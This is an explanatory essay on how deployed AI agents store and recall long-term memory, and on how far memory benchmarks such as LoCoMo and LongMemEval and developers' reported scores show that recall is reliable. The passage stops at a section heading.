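# How far the long-term memory of deployed AI agents can be trusted: tests, claims and silent errors

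## How an AI agent's long-term memory works and what trusting it requires

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, sending an email, editing a file or ordering dinner. Long-term memory is information that the agent stores outside the model's weights and uses in later sessions. As of the end of 2026, several large AI companies offer agents that keep information about their users between sessions and act on it. When a chatbot could only give advice, a mistake in that information led to a poor suggestion, but an agent that also places orders can have the wrong dinner delivered.

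### Why the model needs an outside store

A language model's weights are billions of numbers set during training, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The model produces each reply from those weights and the text in its context window, which is the text it can read at one time. When a session ends, that text is gone, so the next session starts from the same point as the last one did.

In a survey of agent memory, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, call this property statelessness and describe an agent with memory by a formula:

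a_t ~ π_θ(a_t | I, o_t, m_t), where m_t = Retrieve(M, o_t)

The probability that the agent takes action a_t at step t depends on the model's fixed weights θ, the standing instructions I, the current observation o_t (such as the user's latest message) and m_t, the information fetched from the memory store M for that step. M is the files, database or graph that holds everything kept from earlier sessions. The model receives m_t rather than the whole of M, so a fact that is in M but not in m_t has no more effect on the action than a fact that was never recorded.

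*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from long-context modelling, which is about how much text fits into one pass, and from retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents to help with an answer. Memory also requires deciding what to keep, when to change it, which of two conflicting records to accept and what to delete. A system can have a long window or a good retriever and still make these decisions badly. Researchers also experiment with storing memories in the model itself, by editing weights or saving internal states, though Han and colleagues rate that approach weakest for auditing and deletion.

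### One fact from writing to use

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a noodle recipe in March and adds, "I am allergic to peanuts." In September the user tells it to order Thai food for six people on Friday. Whether the March remark affects the September order depends on three stages: write, retrieve and use.

Writing turns the session into stored records. Some systems do this during the conversation and others afterwards. OpenAI's *Dreaming* recounts that ChatGPT's first memory feature wrote only during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something. It could easily miss a passing remark. If a user's mention of a peanut allergy is recorded, the record might be "User is allergic to peanuts" with a date, or it might be "User avoids nuts", which is too broad and omits the medical reason. In many systems, the agent then uses this record instead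 of the user's original sentence.

Between March and September, the allergy record is stored with perhaps hundreds of others. Software may compress these records, merge apparent duplicates, resolve conflicts or let old entries fade. Han and colleagues group these operations under "management". The wording of the allergy record can change during those months even if the user never mentions peanuts again.

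Retrieval fetches records for the task at hand. The September request contains neither "peanut" nor "allergy", so a search for similar text may return a favourite Thai restaurant and last Friday's order but miss the allergy. The agent may also not search at all. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when relevant context is likely to improve the answer.

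The last stage is use. Even when the allergy record is in the context window with the request, the model still has to connect peanuts with satay sauce and pad thai, and then choose other dishes or warn the restaurant. It could also wrongly apply one guest's restriction to all six.

The user sees only the order. A dish full of peanuts looks the same whichever stage failed, and a safe dish may be luck.

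### Kinds of memory store

The simplest form of memory is the transcript, which Luo and colleagues call linear storage. It keeps text in chronological order, and the oldest part typically drops out first when space runs short. The March remark would be lost early. Four other designs avoid that particular loss, and a single product can combine them.

One design stores the original text of old conversations and retrieves passages by similarity. The software converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors close together. It then converts each new request into a vector and returns the nearest passages, sometimes giving extra weight to recent or important ones. This preserves the user's exact words, but a passage can be close in meaning to a request without being true. "I live in Leeds" and "I have moved to York" are both close to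 a question about the user's address, but only one is still right. Luo and colleagues say more generally that outdated knowledge often fails without any overt sign, because a false record can remain highly relevant in meaning.

In a second design, a model reads each conversation and extracts short facts from it. Han and colleagues give the example of Mem0, a memory system with explicit operations for updating its entries. Short facts take up little space and are easy to correct one at a time, but the extraction leaves out the context of a statement, such as whether the user was joking, quoting someone else's message, or talking about a daughter.

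Graphs store people, things and events as points and the relations between them as links, and some attach dates to the links. A user's peanut allergy becomes a link from the user to peanuts. If the user moves from Leeds to York in June, the software can mark the Leeds link as ended in June and add a link to York, so the store keeps both addresses and shows which is current. Replacing an old record with a newer one, or marking it as out of date, is called supersession. It works only if the software recognises that both records are about the same person and gets the dates right.

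Finally, the store can be a set of notes that the model rewrites. The notes are easy for people to read and can be short enough to load at the start of a session. But each revision replaces the old wording, and without earlier versions or the original conversations, nobody can tell whether the meaning changed.

Han and colleagues trace many failures to designs that put different types of memory into one vector store or one summary. An agent should remember "I am allergic to peanuts" for years but "nothing spicy tonight" only for an evening. They propose storing each fact with its time, source and scope. That seems right for any of the four designs, and it also makes it possible to check the fact later.

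### Background rewriting, or "dreaming"

Until recently, ChatGPT saved most of its memories while the user was talking to it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now also use a process they both call dreaming, which runs between sessions, rereads past material and rewrites the stored memories.

OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024 and supplemented them with the first version of dreaming in April 2025. In the 2026 version, a new architecture built on dreaming, a background process reads across many conversations and synthesises an up-to-date picture of the user, including things the user never asked ChatGPT to remember. OpenAI developed this version to deal with staleness, correctness and scale, and reports better results than with the two earlier versions. In its example, the record "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July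 2026" after the trip, so that ChatGPT again suggests restaurants near home when the user asks for a takeaway dinner.

The first sentence in the example can go out of date without any new message from the user, which is why a store needs rewriting. Rewriting is risky, though, because a plan to travel doesn't establish that the trip happened. If the trip fell through and the user never mentioned it, the rewrite would turn an accurate record of a plan into a false record of an event.

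Anthropic's process, called dreaming, is for developers who build agents on its platform. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported from the company's developer conference that Anthropic announced the feature on 6 May 2026. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews agent sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and reorganises the memories. It looks for patterns that a single agent could not find alone, such as recurring mistakes or preferences that a team shares. Developers can let it update memory automatically or review the changes before they take effect.

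The programme for a later event describes a talk on how dreaming, in Anthropic's words, "verifies and enriches memory between sessions". How much this verification can establish depends on what the process compares a memory with. Checking a note against the original session can catch a mistake in the note. If the process has only other notes, it can check only whether they agree, and they may agree because they share an error.

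### Products with memory at the end of 2026

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, a line of agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers. The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI's Dots explained* that Dots carry context between channels, so a user can start a project in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack. Shivam writes in *Chatbots to always-on AI* that they also retain context across ongoing projects, so users don't have to explain the same task repeatedly.

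Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for developers, stores memories as files. Several agents can use the same store at once, and developers can make organisation-wide material read-only while keeping a user's own files editable. Techzine also reports that the service logs every write and can restore earlier versions. In May 2026 Anthropic listed memory as a public beta and dreaming as a research preview, an earlier stage that developers had to request access to.

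Meta released its agent Muse on 8 September 2026, the date of Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that the agent will act on details a person mentioned only once, such as remembering friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. The peanut case is close to this advertised use. Users can also tell Muse to forget specific things.

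Google's Gemini Spark relies on a looser collection of sources. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* lists chats, connected apps, reusable instructions called skills, and Personal Intelligence, an opt-in personalisation feature. Spark also saves browser data and files from its remote computer for future sessions. *Gemini Spark* (2026), a page on a personal notes site, says Google renamed the product Task in October 2026 and reports finding no separate agent memory product behind it.

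### What a trustworthy memory has to do

A user has good reason to trust an agent's memory if it accurately reflects what people said, is current, attributes information to the right person and source, is available when a task needs it, and makes its gaps clear. OpenAI lists three aims for memory: to carry useful context forward, follow preferences and constraints, and stay current over time. The first and third overlap with the requirements that memory be available and current, and the second adds a requirement for how the agent uses it. The list does not include attribution or clarity about gaps, although some of OpenAI's controls relate to both.

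A record is faithful if it contains no more and no less than its source supports. "User avoids nuts" fails in both directions, since it extends the restriction to almonds and reduces an allergy to a preference. Currency is separate, because a record can reproduce the user's words exactly and still be a year out of date. The two can conflict, as when overwriting an old address keeps the store current but destroys evidence of what the user once said. This is one argument for keeping superseded records with their dates.

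The more an agent reads, the harder it is to attribute each fact to the right person and source. If Muse keeps track of friends' diets, its memory holds several people's restrictions, and attaching "allergic to peanuts" to the wrong guest is dangerous. An allergy the user stated in a chat also deserves more weight than one a model inferred from a forwarded email. Making that distinction later requires provenance, the record of who said something, when and through which channel. ChatGPT's early memories had little of it. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explained that memories were not linked to specific conversations and that deleting a chat did not erase them. ChatGPT can now show sources below a response, though they may not include every factor that shaped it. The write log in Claude Managed Agents gives more provenance, but to the developer and not necessarily to the person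 whose facts are in the files.

The September dinner order tests the availability requirement. The allergy record has to be in the context window when the agent places the order, even though the request doesn't mention the allergy. A user who looks up the record on a settings page can confirm that it is correct, but not that it will be in the context window when the agent orders.

To be open about gaps, an agent should abstain, that is, say that it does not know, when its memory store has no answer. The user should also be able to find out what the store contains. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT does not retain every detail and that its memory summary is a high-level view that may omit things. A user who checks the summary and finds no entry for peanuts therefore cannot tell whether the system lacks the fact or just does not display it.

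### Capability and reliability

A capability claim is a statement that a system can remember, usually supported by an average test score. Reliability is how consistently the system's memory is right across repeated uses, users and time in deployment. The two differ greatly, even under favourable assumptions.

An agent that plans a trip or a dinner for six may well consult ten remembered facts in one task. If it recalls each fact correctly 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of getting all ten right. For twenty facts, the chance falls to about 36%. To get all ten right 95% of the time, it would need to recall each one correctly about 99.5% of the time.

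In practice, errors are correlated because many recalls can depend on the same record, and if that record is wrong, they are all wrong. If a store holds 100 facts, five of them false, and retrieval is perfect, average accuracy across the store is 95%. An agent that consults one randomly chosen fact ten times has a 95% chance of being right every time and a 5% chance of being wrong every time. If it consults ten different facts chosen at random, its chance of making no errors is about 58%, close to the figure for independent errors.

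Errors may also be concentrated among certain users, such as those who have moved often or manage the affairs of several relatives. Suppose nine users in ten get perfect recall and the tenth gets the right answer half the time. Average accuracy is again 95%. Nine users would report that memory works flawlessly, while the tenth would have about one chance in a thousand of getting ten correct answers in a row.

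Memory systems also spread errors as they run. A background rewrite can apply the same misunderstanding to many records, and a shared store can pass one bad entry to every agent that reads it. An agent's own actions can also lead to false records. If the agent orders satay and the user says nothing, a later pass may record that the user likes satay, and the agent may then use that record instead of the one about the allergy. Luo and colleagues cite research in which agents performed worse when the store grew without restriction, as errors spread through memory and contaminated what the agents learned.

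The 60% figure therefore illustrates how errors accumulate and is not a forecast for any product. Dependence between errors also makes asking the agent again, the most natural check, less reliable. If errors were independent, a second matching answer would be good evidence that the first was right. But two answers that come from the same false record will also match, and the user may become more confident in the mistake.

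## What the standard memory benchmarks measure

Several developers of memory systems now publish benchmark scores near 95%. An agent that recalls each fact with 95% probability has about a 60% chance of getting ten facts right. A memory benchmark consists of a history, such as a series of conversations, with questions about it and an answer key. The system processes the history and answers the questions, and its score is the average mark. Developers most often cite LoCoMo and LongMemEval, both from 2024. MemoryAgentBench and BEAM are newer and mostly use longer histories.

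### LoCoMo

Maharana and colleagues released LoCoMo in 2024. They had language models write long chats between two invented people, each with a personality and a timeline of life events, and human annotators checked the chats for consistency. The two people talk to each other, not to an assistant. *AMA* (2026) gives the size of the version in general use: ten conversations, averaging 27 sessions and about 16,600 tokens each. Tokens are the word fragments that models read, and 16,600 of them make roughly 12,000 English words.

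LoCoMo has 1,986 questions, according to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), but the usual score covers only 1,540. Of these, 841 ask for a single fact, 282 require combining facts, 321 concern dates and the order of events, and 96 require general knowledge as well as the conversation. The other 446 are adversarial questions whose answers aren't in the conversation, so the system should abstain. Because the usual score leaves them out, it doesn't measure whether a system abstains when it should. In October 2026, *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* still excluded them, "following prior work".

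A reply can be right without repeating the answer key's wording, so most developers now use an LLM judge, a language model that compares each reply with the key. The judge in *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) uses the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Both papers call the result accuracy, but the two judges may not be equally strict.

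The scoring software can also be wrong. AutoMem, a developer of memory software, found that the LoCoMo data contain no correct answers for the adversarial questions. Its scoring program compared each reply to those questions with an empty string, which always matched, so the score was 100%. Another bug had held its score on date questions at 22.2%, which rose to 92.1% after AutoMem fixed the program.

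### LongMemEval

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests memory of a user's conversations with an assistant. A language model wrote background paragraphs about invented users, and experts turned these into 500 questions, listing the statements a system needs to answer each one. Two models then acted out conversations in which the user makes those statements in passing. For example, a user talking about audiobooks mentions a 45-minute commute, and the later question is how long the commute takes. Experts edited the conversations, and a program inserted them among unrelated chats.

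LongMemEval-S, the smaller version, has a separate history of about 115,000 tokens for each question. LongMemEval-M has 500 sessions per history, or about 1.5 million tokens. The questions cover details that the user or the assistant stated, preferences, facts spread over several sessions, dates, and facts that changed. Thirty questions have a false premise, such as one about the fish in a tank that the user never mentioned. GPT-4o marks the answers, and Wu and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time.

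They also tested ChatGPT's memory by hand in August 2024, using 97 of the questions and short histories of three to six sessions. ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, answered 58% correctly. The same model got 92% right when it could read the sessions directly, so most of the errors came from the memory feature. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chat went on. OpenAI has since replaced that version of memory, but comparing the two scores is still a good way to tell whether errors come from the memory or the model.

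### Current scores

Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) collects the scores that developers report for their own systems. Mem0 is itself one of those developers.

| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroMemory | 96.1% | none listed |
| Zep | 94.7% | 71.2% |
| Mem0 | 92.5% | 94.4% |
| ByteRover | 92.2% or 96.1% | 92.8% |
| Dakera | 88.2% | none listed |

ByteRover has published two LoCoMo figures in different places. The table can't be used to rank the systems, because each developer chose its own answering model, judge and retrieval settings. Mem0 attributes much of the disagreement between LoCoMo scores to these choices. Developers who test each other's systems, as in the dispute between Mem0 and Zep, get very different results.

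### MemoryAgentBench

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) argues that LoCoMo's conversations are too short to challenge current models and that LongMemEval's cover too few topics. The paper's alternative, MemoryAgentBench, has 2,071 questions and histories that average between 103,000 and 1.44 million tokens, depending on the task. The benchmark feeds each history to the agent in chunks, in order, so the agent must decide what to keep before it sees any question, as deployed agents must.

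The questions test four abilities. The first is accurate retrieval, where the agent finds passages in long documents and dialogues. This part includes a version of LongMemEval that Hu and colleagues repackaged as five long histories with 300 questions. The second is test-time learning, where the agent learns a task from examples, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. The third is long-range understanding, where it summarises novels or answers questions about detective stories. The fourth is selective forgetting, where the agent is given a fact and later a contradictory version, and has to answer from the later one. Memory products have done especially badly on selective forgetting.

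Many of the benchmark answers are labels or short facts, which take less judgement to mark than free text. Much of the material is novels, encyclopedic facts and labelled sentences. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can keep and find information in a long text, but weaker evidence that it can keep track of a person whose circumstances change.

### BEAM

Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, criticised tests that join unrelated sessions, because abrupt changes of topic make the relevant part easy to separate from the rest. In their benchmark, BEAM, each conversation follows one storyline. A model writes a plan with the user's circumstances, relationships and a timeline, and models then write both the user's and the assistant's turns from it. The longest conversations use ten linked plans. BEAM has 100 conversations of 100,000 to 10 million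 tokens and 2,000 questions, with two questions per conversation on each of ten abilities. The abilities include noticing contradictions between distant statements and following an instruction from much earlier.

For BEAM, human evaluators select the questions and break each ideal answer into separate points. An LLM judge gives zero, half or full marks for each point, except on questions about the order of events, where the score measures how closely the answer's order matches the ideal one. A BEAM score of 64% is therefore an average that includes partial marks, and the share of completely correct answers could be quite different.

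In the original BEAM tests, Tavakoli and colleagues gave Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, as much of the conversation as it could use directly. It scored 26% at one million tokens and 10% at ten million. With their own memory design, the same model scored 34% and 27%. Mem0 now reports 64.1% and 48.6% at those lengths, though part of the increase may come from a better answering model. Both scores are well below those Mem0 reports on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, so BEAM can still measure improvements in good systems.

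### Errors in LoCoMo's answer key

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports 99 errors in the answer key for the 1,540 questions normally used, or 6.4%. It counted only errors that would make a score wrong. One answer names a car as a "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation contains only the words "this beauty" and a picture with the caption "a red sports car". The model name appears in the search term an annotator used to find the picture, and memory systems do not normally receive that term. Another answer gives the wrong date for "last Saturday". In 24 questions the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker, so a system that tracks speakers correctly is marked wrong.

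Penfield Labs also tested the judge, GPT-4o-mini. The lab generated a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to each of the 1,540 questions, then had the judge mark them using the prompts and settings from published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of the wrong answers as correct.

The judge caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but passed nearly two-thirds of the vague answers that named the right topic and none of the details. If the question is when Maria began pottery classes and the answer key says 2 July, the judge would usually fail "5 August" but often pass "Maria talked about taking up pottery and enjoying it". The overall rate of 63% is so close to the rate for vague answers that the test must have consisted almost entirely of them. The share of a real system's mistakes that the judge would pass depends on how many are vague, so it may not be 63%.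 Vague answers are, however, what one would expect from a system that has found the right conversation and lost the detail.

Penfield Labs competes with established memory products, so it benefits if customers distrust their scores. The company acknowledges in another post that it works on its own memory project, and *Penfield Memory*, a page in G2's software directory, lists a paid plan. But Penfield Labs published all 99 errors along with its method and scripts, so readers can check each disputed answer against the conversation.

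Spencer (2026) notes in *Ground Truth First* that an open issue in LoCoMo's code repository corroborates the audit. Spencer also has a memory library to promote, though it is open source. Errors in answer keys are common in machine learning, and Penfield Labs cites a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues that found an average error rate of 3.3% across ten well-known benchmarks. Later researchers also removed ambiguous questions and answers from LongMemEval to produce *Cleaned Version of LongMemEval*.

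### What a score of 96% can mean

The answer key is wrong for 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 questions. If the judge follows the key strictly, a system that answers every question correctly scores 1,441, or 93.6%. ZeroMemory and ByteRover have reported 96.1%, or 1,480 marks. Even if a system with that score got full marks on the other 1,441 questions, it must have received at least 39 marks on questions where the key is wrong.

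A lenient judge could explain this. Many true answers to the faulty questions are close to the key, as "a red sports car" is close to "Ferrari 488 GTB". If the judge accepted them as often as it accepted the vague answers in the audit, a perfect system would gain about 62 of the 99 marks and score 97.6%. If it accepted them only as often as it accepted wrong names and dates, the system would gain about 11 marks and score 94.3%. A score of 96.1% falls between the two. Penfield's statement that the key mathematically excludes a score of 100% therefore holds only under strict marking.

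The system may also give the same wrong answers as the answer key. That could happen if the developer loaded the whole data file, including the annotators' search terms, or if the system makes the same mistake with dates as the model that helped to write the test. Developers can also adjust their prompts after seeing which questions their system failed, and a model trained on LoCoMo's published key could repeat it. All of these would raise the score without improving the system's memory.

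The figure may also describe a different test. A developer might have corrected the answer key, dropped some questions or included the adversarial ones. If marking were otherwise strict, AutoMem's original bug would give a perfect system all 446 adversarial marks and a score of 95.0% on the full set. Some published figures measure retrieval rather than answers. Vectorize's *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked* points out that the 96.6% advertised for MemPalace, a competing product, is retrieval recall, which credits the system if relevant text is among the first five results, whether or not a model then answers correctly.

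Finally, Penfield Labs may have counted some defensible answers as errors, which would raise the ceiling. More than one of these explanations can apply at once. A developer with a score above 93.6% would help most by publishing its system's answers to the 99 questions. If those answers include the Ferrari 488 GTB, the system almost certainly had access to information from outside the conversation.

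Scores below the ceiling have the same problem with the judge. Suppose a system answers a fraction a of the questions correctly, and the judge accepts all its correct answers and a fraction f of its wrong ones. Leaving the faulty key aside, the published score is then

score = a + (1 − a) × f

For a score of 92.5%, the true accuracy is about 92% if f is 0.11, the rate for specific errors, but only about 80% if f is 0.63, the rate for vague answers. The true value of f for each product depends on the judge and the kind of mistakes the product makes, and neither can be determined from an average score.

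### Small differences and uneven errors

Scores also vary by chance. Penfield calculates in *Proposal* that 56% of the comparisons between systems on individual LoCoMo categories are statistically indistinguishable from noise. The smallest category has 96 questions, so a system that gets 73% of them right, which is about Mem0's result, has a 95% margin of error of around nine percentage points either way.

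For the whole test, the same calculation gives a margin of 1.3 points at a score of 92.5%. That is probably too small, because the calculation treats the 1,540 questions as independent, although they come from only ten conversations and one bad record can cause several wrong answers.

Neither of the older tests is well suited to showing how errors are distributed among users. LongMemEval has only one question per simulated history, so a user with a badly damaged memory store and a user with one missing fact can each add one wrong answer. LoCoMo has about 154 scored questions per conversation, enough to detect a badly served user, but its ten conversations are too few to estimate how common such users are.

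### Histories that fit in the context window

A model that can read the whole history does not need a memory system during the test. A benchmark result should therefore come with a full-history baseline, in which the same model reads the entire record and answers the same questions. If the memory system only matches the baseline, it may be cheaper to run, but the test has not shown that it remembers anything the model could not have read directly.

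A model with a context window of one million tokens could hold about 60 LoCoMo conversations at once. Even systems that retrieve only part of a conversation read a good deal of it. Mem0 reports an average of 7,000 tokens per LoCoMo question, equivalent to 42% of the average conversation. Its average is about 6% of the history on LongMemEval-S and less than 0.1% on the longest BEAM conversations. Retrieval on BEAM is therefore far more selective, which makes the lower scores there easier to understand.

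*Convomem Benchmark* (2025), by researchers at Salesforce, presents 75,336 questions and examines when it stops being practical for a model to read the whole conversation history. With histories of fewer than 150 conversations, models that read everything got 70–82% right even on the hardest questions, where the evidence was spread over several messages. Memory systems such as Mem0 got 30–45%, though Mem0 has changed its system since this test. The paper concludes that reading everything works best for the first 30 conversations and remains reasonable up to about 150. Beyond that, cost and delay, rather than a sudden drop in accuracy, usually make some form of retrieval necessary.

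Spencer found the same pattern with three weeks of simulated chat and email, where the full-history baseline equalled or beat the memory systems. A benchmark of that length can show that a memory system loses information, but it is a poor guide to which system will serve a user best after a year.

LongMemEval-S is a less clear case. Its 115,000 tokens nearly filled GPT-4o's 128,000-token window in 2024, and the model did not use the full text well. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o got 60.6% right with the full history and 87.0% with only the relevant sessions. Penfield Labs cites a similar baseline of 60.2% from Mastra, a developer whose own memory system reached 84.2% with the same model. The memory system helped, but according to Penfield Labs it did so by making the text fit comfortably into the window. Windows now range from 200,000 to a million tokens, and the baseline should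 rise as models get better at long texts. A score of 94% on LongMemEval-S is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the same model's score with the full history.

### Questions that a model can answer without the history

A language model may answer a test question about real places, people or products from its training data, even with an empty memory store. MemGym, a 2026 benchmark by Xu and colleagues, checks for this. Spencer reports that Xu and colleagues found leading models answered 70–85% of MemGym's diagnostic questions correctly from prior knowledge when the entities were real. Replacing the entities with fictional ones prevents models from answering this way.

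In LongMemEval, for example, a user asks for the name of the romantic restaurant in Rome that the assistant recommended. The answer is Roscioli, a well-known restaurant that a model with no record of the conversation might guess. The length of an invented user's commute is much harder to guess, and so are most of the personal facts in LoCoMo. MemGym's percentages therefore don't apply directly to LongMemEval or LoCoMo.

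MemoryAgentBench uses some published novels, which a model may have read in training and could therefore answer questions about without using its memory system, although the summarisation task replaces the names of characters and other entities. The test of selective forgetting is partly protected against this because the later version of each fact is false in the real world, so a model that relies on its training gives the old answer and is marked wrong.

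A simple control is to run every question with no memory and report that score next to the others. Without it, a reader cannot tell how much of a score comes from memory. Spencer runs this control and also generates the tests from a scripted record of invented facts.

### What the benchmarks are still good for

A shared test lets developers compare designs cheaply, and it works best when they hold everything else constant. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* compares two systems that share a memory store, answering model, judge and marking prompt, and differ only in how they use the store when a question arrives. Errors in the answer key then affect both systems in much the same way. The difference between the scores is therefore more trustworthy than either score, provided it is larger than the noise and the key does not penalise something that only one system does well, such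 as tracking speakers.

Benchmarks also reveal gross failures. A system that cannot find a plainly stated fact in a 12,000-word conversation is unlikely to do better after a year of use, and ChatGPT's 2024 memory lost information after only a few sessions. A low score from a sound marking program is therefore more informative than a high one. A high score rules out the worst failures on material similar to the test's, which may be enough for a developer choosing between early designs.

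Researchers have answered some of the criticisms with new versions. BEAM and LongMemEval-M have histories too long for most context windows, and LongMemEval-V2 applies the format to web agents. These tests need much more computation than LoCoMo, which may be one reason the older test is still used. Mem0 acknowledges that almost every public benchmark grades what a system retrieves and barely measures whether it chose the right things to store, a problem that longer histories do not solve.

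Most questions in these benchmarks also make clear what the system should look for. A memory system can recall an allergy much more easily when asked "What am I allergic to?" than when asked to order Thai food. LoCoMo-Plus, a 2026 extension of LoCoMo, adds questions closer to the Thai food request. For example, a user might mention adopting a rescue dog in one session and ask what pet food to buy in a later one. The system has to connect the two messages although they share no key words. Penfield Labs considers these questions a real contribution. However, LoCoMo-Plus also includes the original 1,540 questions unchanged, with all 99 errors in their answer key.

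## Developers' claims about memory and the evidence behind them

Companies that sell memory features publish their own results, some from private tests. OpenAI wrote the test that produced its figures for ChatGPT, and Anthropic measured its memory tool on an internal set of search tasks. Mem0 and Zep used a public benchmark, LoCoMo, and have argued over the results since 2025.

### OpenAI's results for ChatGPT

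When OpenAI released the latest version of dreaming in June 2026, it compared the new system with the 2024 and 2025 versions of ChatGPT's memory. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports the scores. On prompts that require a fact about the user, the 2024 version succeeded 41.5% of the time, the 2025 version 67.9% and the new one 82.8%. The score for taking preferences into account rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. On prompts where the passage of time matters, the score rose from 52.2% for the 2025 version to 75.1% for the new one.

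The prompts are ordinary requests, so the test is closer to real use than most of LoCoMo or LongMemEval. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup" without naming the camera, and the response succeeds if it correctly uses the information ChatGPT has about the equipment. Similarly, a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones.

OpenAI does not state how many prompts it used, how long the histories were or whether they came from real users. It also does not name the answering model or explain who or what graded the responses. If each generation of memory ran with the ChatGPT model of its year, part of the gain came from better models. OpenAI gives no full-history baseline to separate that part from the gain due to better memory.

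If OpenAI's figures are taken at face value, errors fell by almost half in a year, from 32.1% to 17.2% for facts and from 47.8% to 24.9% for time-sensitive prompts. The newest system still failed on about one factual prompt in six and one time-sensitive prompt in four in the test. If an agent got each fact right 82.8% of the time and its errors were independent, it would have a 15% chance of getting all ten facts right in a task that needed ten. OpenAI may have chosen unusually hard prompts, in which case the system would do better in everyday use, but the company has not published enough about the test to tell.

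### Anthropic's 39% gain

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, a post from 29 September 2025, introduced two features. Context editing removes old tool results, such as web pages the agent has finished reading, when the context window is nearly full. The memory tool lets the agent create, read, change and delete files that persist between conversations. On Anthropic's internal search tasks, they improved performance by 39% over the baseline when used together, and context editing alone improved it by 29%.

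Context editing alone therefore produced most of the gain. If both percentages refer to the same baseline, adding the memory tool to context editing raised performance by about 8% (1.39/1.29 ≈ 1.08). Anthropic doesn't report a result for the memory tool alone, the number of tasks or the absolute scores. Without absolute scores, a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% success to 28%, or from 60% to 83%.

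The post describes complex, multi-step tasks but reports no test in which an agent returns to its notes in a later session. In a separate evaluation with 100 turns of web search, context editing let agents finish work that would otherwise have failed when the context window filled up. The 39% figure is reasonable evidence that the two features help an agent through a long search, but not that its notes will still be accurate, or that it will use them properly, six months later.

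### The dispute between Mem0 and Zep

In *Mem0* (April 2025), Chhikara, Khant and colleagues compared their company's product, also called Mem0, with six categories of alternative on the LoCoMo benchmark. Mem0's best version scored about 68%, and Zep scored 65.99%. Zep replied that its correct score was 84%. According to Atlan, a software vendor that has compared the two products, Mem0 recalculated that score as 58.44%, alleging that Zep had wrongly included LoCoMo's adversarial questions. Atlan says Zep then claimed 75.14%. Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* now opens with a correction that acknowledges a calculation error.

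The scores are consistent with Mem0's allegation that Zep added its marks on the 446 adversarial questions to its total but still divided by the usual 1,540 questions. Out of 1,540, Zep's original score of 84% is about 1,294 marks, and Mem0's recalculated score of 58.44% is 900. The difference of 394 is a plausible number of marks for the adversarial questions. This error would not explain why Zep's corrected score is still 17 points above Mem0's recalculation.

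Zep also accused Mem0 of setting up Zep's software incorrectly. Mem0 assigned the role of user to both speakers in each conversation, so the software probably treated them as one person whose identity kept changing. Mem0 also added dates to the text of messages instead of entering them in Zep's date field. Both mistakes could plausibly lower accuracy. Zep also complained that Mem0 ran Zep's searches one after another, but this concerns only speed.

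| Zep's LoCoMo score | Source |
|---|---|
| 65.99% | Chhikara and colleagues, April 2025 |
| 84% | Zep's first reply, since corrected |
| 58.44% | Mem0's recalculation of that reply |
| 75.14% | Zep's corrected figure |
| 62% to 83% | Zep's configurations, as listed by Mem0 in April 2026 |
| 94.7% | Zep's product page, 2026 |

The 2025 results do not establish that either Mem0's or Zep's product answered better than a model that simply read the conversation. In Mem0's own experiment, that full-history baseline scored about 73%, five points more than Mem0. Zep's corrected figure is two points above the baseline. Zep gives a margin of ±0.17, which presumably reflects variation between repeated runs, but the sampling error for 1,540 questions is about two points either way.

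The argument has since moved to newer versions. Mem0 reports LongMemEval scores of 93.4% for itself and 71.2% for Zep, but acknowledges that the two results did not come from identical conditions. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* reports a near tie on the same benchmark, with 90.2% for Zep and 90.4% for Mem0, using the same prompts and judge for both. Penfield Labs points to independent researchers who could not reproduce published results for Mem0 and another system, EverMemOS. The scores are weak evidence about whether Mem0 or Zep is better until someone with no product in the comparison tests current versions of both under the same set-up.

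### From a good score to reliable memory

A customer who sees a high score and concludes that an agent's memory will be reliable in deployment is relying on five premises:

1. The marking is right.
2. The test measures memory.
3. The tested version and model are the ones in use.
4. The test histories are as long and changeable as real ones.
5. Average accuracy predicts the failures that cost most.

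The conclusion needs all five, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Whether the marking is right

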